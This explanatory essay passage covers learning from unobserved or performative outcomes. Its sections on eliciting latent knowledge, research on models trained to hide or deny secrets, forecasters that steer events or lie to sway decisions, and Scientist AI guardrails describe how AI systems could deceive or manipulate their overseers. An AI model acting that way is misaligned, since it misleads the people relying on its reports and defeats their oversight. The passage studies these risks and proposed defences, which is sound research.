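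Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. For example, the lenient judge might release 90 out of 100 and the strict judge 80. The researchers can let the algorithm choose ten of the 90 to jail, count the crimes committed by the remaining 80, and compare the total with the crimes committed by the 80 whom the strict judge released. They don't have to guess any missing outcomes, because the outcomes of all 90 are on record and the algorithm only removes people from that group.

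This method can test whether the algorithm chooses better than a strict judge when deciding whom else to jail, but not what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges keep in jail.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These results required releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved from the behaviour of similar defendants who went free. The comparison between judges makes the direction of the result fairly convincing, but the exact sizes depend on estimates that no one can check against records.

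So the judges' predictions could be corrected despite the missing outcomes, but only because the courts happened to assign cases almost at random and somebody noticed that they could use this.

### Late outcomes and missing witnesses

Distance in time is often less of an obstacle to prediction than it seems, because successful short-term forecasts can support a distant one if the same mechanism produces both outcomes. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2200 with great confidence, although no one working today will see it, because the same equations have predicted hundreds of earlier eclipses.

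Forecasts about the solvent and dementia have much weaker support of this kind. Researchers can measure something that changes sooner, such as damage to cells in a dish, but they then have to assume how that early sign relates to the later disease. Checking that assumption properly means waiting for some people to grow old, and people may base decisions on a wrong model for decades before then.

Catastrophes that kill everyone are a harder case, because they break the scoring rule itself. Suppose the true chance of such a catastrophe this year is p, and a forecaster puts it at x. If the year passes safely, the forecaster's loss is −ln(1−x). If the catastrophe happens, nobody is left to record the loss of −ln x. The expected loss that anyone will ever record is therefore

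−(1−p) ln(1−x),

and this is lowest at x = 0 for every value of p below 1. Log loss rewards honesty only when someone records both outcomes. A forecaster who says 1% every year will lose about 0.01 a year to a rival who says zero, and the rival will stay ahead for as long as anybody is keeping score.

People can still learn about such risks from near misses and smaller accidents, or by testing the parts of a system separately. These methods work well when a catastrophe would be a larger version of something familiar, but poorly when it would come from a combination of factors that has never occurred. In that case, a wrong belief about the risk could go uncorrected for as long as people exist.

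### The diamond in the vault

Even when an AI system has an accurate picture of something its developers can't see, they may be unable to extract that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced this problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI protects a diamond in the vault by operating locks, traps and other machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The AI's predictor takes images from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

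Some of the actions the system finds may protect the diamond, but others may let a thief swap it for a fake, or place a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted videos look equally good in each case. More cameras would help, but a system that searches through enough complicated plans might find one that makes the diamond look safe on all of them.

The predictor gets excellent feedback, because the camera soon shows whether each prediction was right. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief enters, the predictor presumably has to represent the thief's tampering somewhere in its calculations. The owners want to know about the tampering, so they add a reporter, another part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

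They can train the reporter only where they know the answers, so they use simple scenarios in which any tampering is obvious. At least two reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space, for example, and the translator would search those points for the diamond and report where it is.
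- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

In the simple scenarios people are never fooled, so the two give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when tampering is good enough to fool people, which is exactly when the owners need the truth. If the people who write the training answers make a mistake, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake.

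Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that would work even in the worst case. One person proposes a way of training the reporter, and another tries to describe a possible world in which it would fail. They described such failures for every method they considered, including methods that favor the direct translator. This doesn't show that an ordinary network would learn the human simulator. The direct translator might well be more natural to learn, since the predictor has already inferred most of what the reporter needs. But nobody could confirm that by checking the reporter's answers in the cases that matter.

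### What training can and cannot guarantee

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that a year's work would bring them much closer to a solution, or at least show why the problem was so difficult. The clearest results since then are about why it is difficult. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct.

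They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the system's best guess. For a capable enough system with enough information, the two coincide, so rewarding correct answers during training also rewards honesty. But suppose an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or faulty and never makes a mistake. A system trained on these labels might learn to report whether code is correct, or to report what the engineer would think. Both policies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers when someone later writes code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

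If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and they follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the system may or may not imitate it. This weaker result assumes that the training method does not favor any system over another that performs equally well. Real training methods do favor some systems, and developers can also look inside a network, so the theorem does not rule out a solution that uses either of these facts.

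Experiments give some grounds for hope. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes work by Alex Mallen and colleagues, who trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could often recover the right answer from the middle of the network even when the model gave the wrong one. In 2025 another group trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Such experiments show that a model's answers can differ from information inside it, and that the information may still be readable. But the researchers had planted the errors and secrets themselves, so they could check what they extracted, which the owners of the vault couldn't do.

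*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) changes the training instead. A model learns to satisfy evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. In use, it is asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator. If it has learned how answers should change as evaluators improve, it may extend that trend beyond the best evaluator available. It is reasonable to hope so, but no ideal evaluator labelled any of the training data, so the data don't determine what the model does when asked to satisfy one.

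Some researchers aim for less than a full solution. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that a proposed predictor, Scientist AI, might not reveal all of its knowledge, but that with enough data and computing power its confident statements would be true. People could then refuse any action it did not rate as safe with high confidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which develops the same design, also acknowledges that the latent knowledge problem is not fully resolved.

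### Proofs about a model of the world

Another proposal is for people to write down the world model and inspect it, instead of extracting it from a network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures became rare once engineers had a proper theory.

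The proposal relies mainly on the world model, and critics have objected most strongly to that part. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that the approach has only moved the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. One related proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

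Andrew Dickson makes a similar case using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified properties of its landing software, but the proofs covered only the program, not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Dickson also points out that a leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and a harmful sequence might take years to do its damage.

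Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right every time, although it doesn't give the temperature itself. To be reliable, a model's range of possibilities must always include what actually happens. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat, the hardest part to model, with three extra springs, and the robot still learned to beat most people. A proof could also cover only the near future, by showing that for the next two steps the system will remain in a state from which a simpler backup controller can return it to safety. A monitor would check for departures from the model and hand control to the backup if it found any.

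This is a good answer for vehicles, power stations and other machinery with well-understood physics, but it is less convincing where people are part of the system. Critics asked how anyone would set reliable limits on human psychology, and if a model allows people to do almost anything, a verifier will rarely be able to prove that an action is safe. Like the vault's owners, the monitor can only detect errors that reach its sensors, so a slow poison would not trigger it.

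Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 90% if ε is 1 in 10,000, but only about 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000. The formula is correct, but using it requires an estimate of ε, and the hardest errors to estimate are those about consequences nobody has seen.

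They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. That seems right, but an accurate model inside an AI is of little use to a verifier unless people can read it, which is the problem of the vault again. A verifier also needs to know much more than the AI does, because the AI needs only one way to cause harm and the verifier has to rule out every way.

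In the DNA case, the world model looks harder to get right than the values. Almost everyone agrees that a machine shouldn't make a plague, and the hard part is knowing which sequences would cause one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the same is partly true of harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Harm is sometimes hard to specify too, since people disagree about borderline cases.

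### Whether values face a further limit

Hidden consequences weaken the training of values at least as much as the training of world models, because every limit described so far applies to values too. A person who can't see whether the diamond is real can't reward an AI for keeping it safe, and a rater who doesn't know what a piece of advice will lead to can't reliably reward good advice.

Observing an outcome is also not enough to judge it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may care about things the study's algorithm did not predict, such as violent crime or racial inequity. Releasing every defendant and recording everything that followed would have supplied the missing outcomes, but the city would still have had to decide how many missed court dates justify keeping a person in jail.

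New instruments can reveal facts that no one could observe before. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from where the calculations had put it. His observation confirmed the theory and corrected the predicted position. People learn about their values from new facts too, as someone might give up milk after learning what it does to them. But those facts only give people a better basis for a judgement they still have to make, whereas Galle's observation gave astronomers the right answer.

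Making a system pursue the intended aim is even harder. Friedl and colleagues prove a general result about goals that includes their honesty result as a special case. If two goals lead to the same best behaviour in every training situation but to very different behaviour elsewhere, training that accepts any capable system may produce one with the wrong goal. This closely resembles the problem of the two explanations of the treatment, because in both cases two candidates fit all the data but differ on something nobody has tried.

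Becoming more capable affects a system's world model and its values differently. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that a system which performs optimally under every change to its environment must have learned the true causes in that environment. A system that recommends the useless treatment will eventually do badly in some new situation, whether it aims to cure people or to sell them something. But Richens and Everitt take the system's goal as given, so their result gives no similar guarantee that the goal is right.

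The result is idealised because no real system performs optimally under every change, and a system needs to learn only the causes that matter to its goal. Competence also doesn't help with consequences that no one observes. Within these limits, the result supports the argument that competent systems correct their own factual errors.

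## Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default will usually charge the applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Similarly, a navigation app that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. A weather forecast is not performative, because it has no effect on the weather.

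The argument that reality corrects beliefs assumes that events will show a false forecast to be wrong. But a performative forecast, one that affects the outcome it predicts, can make itself true, so the forecaster never sees an error. It can also make itself false, and then correcting it may only produce a new error.

### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem in 1928. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority changes what people buy, sell and produce, and so changes the economy it was meant to describe. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasts reliable. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called false beliefs that make themselves true "self-fulfilling prophecies". His best-known example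 is a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing.

Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern in a 1954 paper, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in another. They asked whether a published forecast could still come true after everyone had reacted to it. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal. A curve showing how outcomes respond to forecasts starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

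So Morgenstern was wrong to think that publishing a forecast must make it inaccurate. The proof assumes that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump. It doesn't show how to find the self-consistent forecast, or whether anyone should want it.

### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a regulator publishes a forecast p of the chance of a bank run. The forecast frightens depositors, so the actual chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8p. The regulator starts with p = 0, counts how often runs occur at many similar banks, and publishes that frequency as the next forecast. Runs occur 10% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.1. That forecast raises the frequency to 18%, and the next three forecasts are 0.18, 0.244 and 0.295. After twenty revisions the forecast is 0.494, and it keeps approaching 0.5.

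The revisions stop at 0.5 because it is the only solution of p = 0.1 + 0.8p. It is therefore the only calibrated forecast, meaning the only one that matches how often runs happen. Each revision was an honest response to evidence, but together they made runs five times as common.

To see how accurate each forecast is, count a run as 1 and no run as 0, and take the squared difference between outcome and forecast. Squared error is a proper scoring rule when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Here the expected error is

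(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

| Published forecast | How often runs occur | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.154 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

The only calibrated forecast, 0.5, is also the least accurate, because publishing it makes runs happen half the time, and events that happen half the time are the hardest to predict. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each miscalibrated by ten percentage points, but publishing either one makes the outcome easier to predict.

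The two best forecasts also have the same expected squared error, so a regulator who cares only about that error has no reason to prefer the world where runs occur 10% of the time to the one where they occur 90% of the time. Log loss doesn't break the tie. It penalizes false certainty more heavily, so the best forecasts move to about 4% and 96%, where runs occur about 13% and 87% of the time, but these two forecasts also have equal expected loss.

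A regulator could still discover the formula 0.1 + 0.8p, which is an ordinary fact about depositors, by publishing different forecasts and counting the runs. The regulator would then have an excellent world model that correctly predicted the effect of each possible announcement, but would still have to decide what to announce. This is therefore a weaker objection to the claim that predictions are learnable than to the hope that a predictor needs only accuracy. Learning the formula would also do harm, because the surest way to measure the effect of a forecast of 1 is to publish it repeatedly, which would cause many runs.

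### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended these ideas from single forecasts to machine-learning models. Its central concept is the distribution map D, which takes a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. In the bank example, θ is the forecast p, and under D(p) a run occurs with probability 0.1 + 0.8p.

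- The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces.
- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on those same data. Retraining it would return the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

The forecast of 0.5 is stable, but the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1. When predictions don't affect outcomes, the same models are both stable and optimal, so the difference doesn't matter in ordinary machine learning.

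Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The smoothness β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. The curvature γ measures how steeply the loss rises around its lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

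ε < γ/β,

and that each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the bank example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.8. The distance from 0.5 therefore shrinks by a fifth in each round, from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256.

Weak effects do little harm. Suppose an event would have a 70% chance if nobody forecast it, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.05 points to that chance. By a formula that Perdomo and colleagues derive for this kind of case, the stable forecast is 71.1% and the optimal one is 72.2%, so a forecaster who wants the best score will exaggerate only slightly. But if more than half of any change in the forecast passes through to the outcome, expected squared error curves downward instead of upward, as in the bank example, and the best forecast is always at one of the extremes.

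Strong or sudden effects can also prevent retraining from settling. Suppose drivers fill a road whenever an app puts the chance of congestion at 50% or less, and avoid it otherwise. A forecast of 0% fills the road, so the app retrains and forecasts 100%. That empties the road, so the app retrains and forecasts 0% again. The cycle never ends because no forecast is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites recent work by Ioannis Anagnostides and others showing that even when a stable model exists, finding it can belong to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

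Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Choosing at random among the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable, however people respond to the predictions. In the traffic example, the app would switch at random between forecasts just below and just above 50%. The road would be full half the time, and no fixed forecast would have done better on the resulting data. Common methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each observation, are no-regret for many kinds of loss. This helps explain why systems that retrain on data their own predictions have influenced don't usually become unstable.

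But stability is a weak form of correctness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it produces give no reason to change it. Suppose the regulator currently publishes 0.5 and is considering publishing 0. On the existing data, where runs occur half the time, a forecast of 0 has an error of 0.50, twice that of the current forecast, so the evidence seems to rule it out. But if the regulator published 0, runs would become rarer and the error would fall to 0.10. The whole gain would come from what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, which is moving the data to where prediction is easier, and none from what they call learning, which is doing better on the existing data.

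*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that anyone can test a model for stability by retraining it on the data it produces. To test it for optimality, they would also have to consider the data every other model would have produced, which don't exist unless someone deploys those models too.

### Calibrated and still the worst

The proofs of 1954 did not show how to find a self-consistent forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an efficient method always exists if forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the information used to make them. The outcomes may respond to the forecasts in any way, including with sudden jumps.

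The method starts from algorithms designed for a harder game, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. These algorithms track their past errors and choose each new forecast so that the errors cancel out over time, whatever the opponent does. A population reacting to forecasts can't be harder to handle than an opponent trying to make them wrong, so Perdomo runs such an algorithm for n rounds, saves the forecasting rule from each round, and picks one of the saved rules at random for each new case. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary statistics. The result can also hold within many subgroups at once, so that a health forecast is right on average for smokers, for people over 60, and for smokers over 60.

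Perdomo then shows that a forecaster can achieve this and still predict badly. Suppose the chance of an event is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. No single forecast is calibrated, because the event's chance is always one percentage point away from it. A forecaster who chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, since the two errors cancel. But the expected squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting either 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% or 99% of the time, respectively.

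The calibrated forecaster passes every continuous statistical test that compares forecasts with outcomes, and someone who saw only the data would think the forecasts had no influence on events. Yet the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Repeatedly correcting mistakes brings a forecaster of eclipses or rain steadily closer to the best available forecast, but in this example it leads to the worst one.

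### Accurate models that do harm

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives one medical example of a prediction that can cause the outcome it predicts and another of a prediction that can prevent it. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home.

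In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues describe mathematically a set of models that harm patients when doctors use them to choose treatments, but that still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well afterwards. Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. A hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always treated everybody. It trains a model on its records and then decides to treat only patients whose predicted chance of surviving the year is above 60%.

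| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survivors out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 80% | 50% | 130 |
| Hospital follows the model | 80% | 20% | 100 |

The new policy causes 30 deaths, yet the model now distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better than before. The chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half, has risen from 66% to 80%. The one remaining warning sign is that the model predicted 50% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. If the hospital retrains the model, it will predict 20% for these patients and the warning sign will disappear. The model's average squared error will then be lower than it was when everyone was treated.

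The deaths are recorded, so the consequence is observed, but the records confirm the model. They don't show the survival rate that fast-growing cases would have had with treatment, a figure the hospital had before it changed its policy.

Helpful predictions have the reverse problem. If patients with a predicted readmission risk of 40% receive extra care and only 20% return, the model looks badly wrong. Retraining lowers the prediction to 20%, staff stop the extra care, and readmissions go back up to 40%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result: a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has changed nothing. Hospitals that test a model only by comparing its predictions with later outcomes may therefore reject it because it helped patients.

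*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the Dropout Early Warning System that Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each student in grades 6 to 9 to score their risk of dropping out. The department said the predictions could lead to interventions that kept students in school. But it gave schools no rules for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

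Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using nearly a decade of data. The scores accurately sorted students by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the evidence could not rule out an effect of zero. The researchers also argue that the state could have directed help just as efficiently by looking only at students' schools and districts, without individual scores.

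In Wisconsin, getting the predictions right was the easy part, which fits the claim that people can learn to predict well from outcomes. People there learned much less from a decade of outcomes about whether the predictions did any good. This was partly a failure of data collection, since more records of what schools tried would have helped.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

A system trained only on past events, like the language model that Turtel and colleagues trained on old news questions, has no direct incentive to steer, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways steering could still arise. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models that prove most accurate in use, and those might be the ones that make events predictable.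 Or a system might learn from past data to aim for accuracy in general, and apply that aim once its forecasts have effects. In the extreme case, such a system would have a reason to prefer dead people to live ones, because the dead are easier to predict.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a forecast can influence the outcome, forecasters who maximise a proper score generally don't report what they believe will happen once the forecast is out. One remedy for yes/no questions is to change the scoring rule. They found that if the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule brings the best-scoring report as close as one likes to a self-consistent forecast.

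The bank run shows how such a rule can work. Choose a large number K and pay the forecaster e^(Kp)(1 + K(1 − p)) points after a run and e^(Kp)(1 − Kp) points otherwise. If forecasts had no influence, this would be a proper scoring rule. With a run probability of 0.1 + 0.8p, the expected payment is highest at p = 0.5 + 4/K. The best-paid forecast is 0.6 when K is 40 and 0.51 when K is 400, so the forecaster no longer gains by going to extremes. But with K at 40, the stakes are already more than ten billion times as large for a forecast of 0.6 as for 0. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can do this in general for questions with more than two possible outcomes. And where the rule works, it rewards the regulator for publishing 0.5, the forecast that makes half the banks suffer runs.

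Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the decision-maker might take. If the forecast affects the world only through that decision, it can't affect the outcome once the decision is fixed. But the forecaster can lie to influence which action the decision-maker chooses. Hudson explains this with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A good outcome has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the decision-maker chooses A, and the expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for A, the decision-maker chooses B, where the outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

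Hudson removes this incentive by using two or more forecasters and scoring each one on the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by getting the decision-maker to choose a more predictable action, because that raises everyone's score equally. Suppose one forecaster still reports 20% for A while another honestly reports 50%, and the decision-maker trusts the more favourable forecast for each action and so chooses A. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69, so after subtraction the dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.22 points and the honest one to gain 0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they prefer and receives honest forecasts about it. In a small simulated environment, training on this competitive score also removed manipulation that models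 had already learned.

The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information and share blind spots, and competition doesn't reveal an error that all of them make. The basic version gives only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. The method also doesn't help the regulator much, because depositors react to the forecast without waiting for anyone's decision. Where it works, it keeps prediction separate from preference, and the decision-maker has to supply the preference.

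### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero are developing Scientist AI, a system meant to predict the effects of its own answers without choosing answers for their effects. People write to persuade, sell and deceive, so a system that learns to continue their text may also learn to pursue their goals. LawZero therefore proposes to put each statement in the training data in context. "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a particular source made this claim on a particular date, and only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine someone flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claims, while a system trained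 on data in this form would learn more about the people who make them.

The system still has to work out whether the Earth is flat. Training requires it to treat the truth of every recorded claim as a latent variable and to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, given everything else. The hope is that facts will usually explain the data better than the alternatives, because one fact about a chemical can account for measurements and reports from hundreds of laboratories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the technical argument and sets out requirements for this conversion of the data, but it does not give a finished algorithm for doing it.

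The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor trains on a fixed set of data. Developers can't choose the version that proved most accurate after release, because that would favour versions that steer events toward their own predictions. If developers later observe the effects of an answer, they may add them to a future system's training data as ordinary records.

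The mathematical version of this requirement uses symmetry. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line, partly by chance and partly in response to forecasts. If we swap left and right throughout the future, a consequence-invariant predictor's behaviour must be mirrored too. The predictor therefore can't push the marker towards a point five steps to the right of its current position. It could still push the marker towards the centre, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out many hidden goals but not all. The symmetry also gives no protection where the past already determines what will happen.

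To handle performativity, the designers ask the predictor what the chance of a run would be if its published answer were some number q, regardless of the answer it actually gives. For the bank, the correct reply is 10% when q is 0, 50% when q is 0.5 and 90% when q is 1. Each question has one right answer, which the predictor can't change by answering differently. Ordinary software outside the predictor then looks for a value of q that equals the chance predicted for it, and publishes that value. If several values match, the software must choose among them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm.

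This neatly turns a choice back into a set of facts. Those facts may be hard to learn, though, because we can observe only what happened after the answer that was published. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring the system evaluates such counterfactuals accurately is still an open problem.

For the bank, the only matching value is 0.5, so without a guardrail the software would publish the forecast that makes runs common. The guardrail is supposed to use the predictor to compare the odds of a specified harm if the software publishes an answer with the odds if it doesn't, and withhold the answer if the increase is too large. Suppose runs occur 10% of the time when nobody publishes anything. Publishing 0.5 would raise the odds of a run from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase, and a reasonably strict guardrail would block it. But somebody has to specify that bank runs are a harm and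 decide how much extra risk is acceptable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls the choice of harm a normative decision that people should make, and doesn't try to resolve it.

The paper's main safety theorem is about predictors that are dangerous even behind the guardrail. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss, and concludes that at any point in training

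chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The algebra is simple, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. For example, to let a chatbot damage the mental health of 100 users, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The paper gives this figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.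 But errors in real systems often have a common cause. A predictor could make all 10,000 mistakes because of a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone.

C is plausibly small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors, but nobody can directly calculate C or R. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search would not show that R is small. The argument also needs a guardrail that would be adequate if the predictor were perfectly honest, including when the effects of many individually acceptable answers add up. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, interactions between several such predictors, or honest mistakes caused by missing data.

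The designers also don't expect an honest predictor to discover what is right. They store a sentence such as "torture is wrong" as something that a person said, because everyone can agree that the person said it, whatever they think about moral facts. If the sentence is also true or false, the paper offers "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth", and observes that human scientists have no such guarantee either. The method learns about unobserved facts by finding what best explains the records, so whether it could learn moral facts depends on whether wrongness explains anything, a question on which Harman and Sturgeon disagreed.

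## Value judgements inside descriptive models

A model that only makes predictions can still depend on value judgements. Its developers decide what it should predict, how to classify cases, which errors count as large and which parts of the world it is acceptable to get wrong. If these decisions change the model's answers, people may have to settle some questions about values before they can get a world model right. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly with human scientists in mind.

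### How sure is sure enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) compares testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing whether a batch of belt buckles is defective. Neither test gives certainty, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. We would demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people. Philosophers call the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work, because their job is to accept and reject hypotheses.

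Before Rudner, people had argued that values enter science when someone chooses a problem to study. Rudner finds this argument weak, because critics can reply that the choice comes before the science starts. A standard of evidence, by contrast, is part of the scientific method. Statisticians at the time usually accepted a 5%, 1% or 0.3% chance of a false alarm, and Rudner quotes an admission in a textbook that there was "nothing sacred" about these numbers.

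Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child. Suppose the batch has a 99.9% chance of containing no live virus. Using it is worthwhile if

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm,

where p is the chance that it is safe. A vet who thinks an infected monkey is 100 times as bad as a successful vaccination is good needs p to be above 100/101, or about 99%, and should use the batch. A doctor who puts the ratio for a child at 10,000 needs about 99.99% and should refuse it. No single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both of them, but a single probability does, because each can combine it with their own values.

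A forecaster trained with log loss fits this division of labour well because it outputs a probability and never has to determine whether that probability is high enough to act on.

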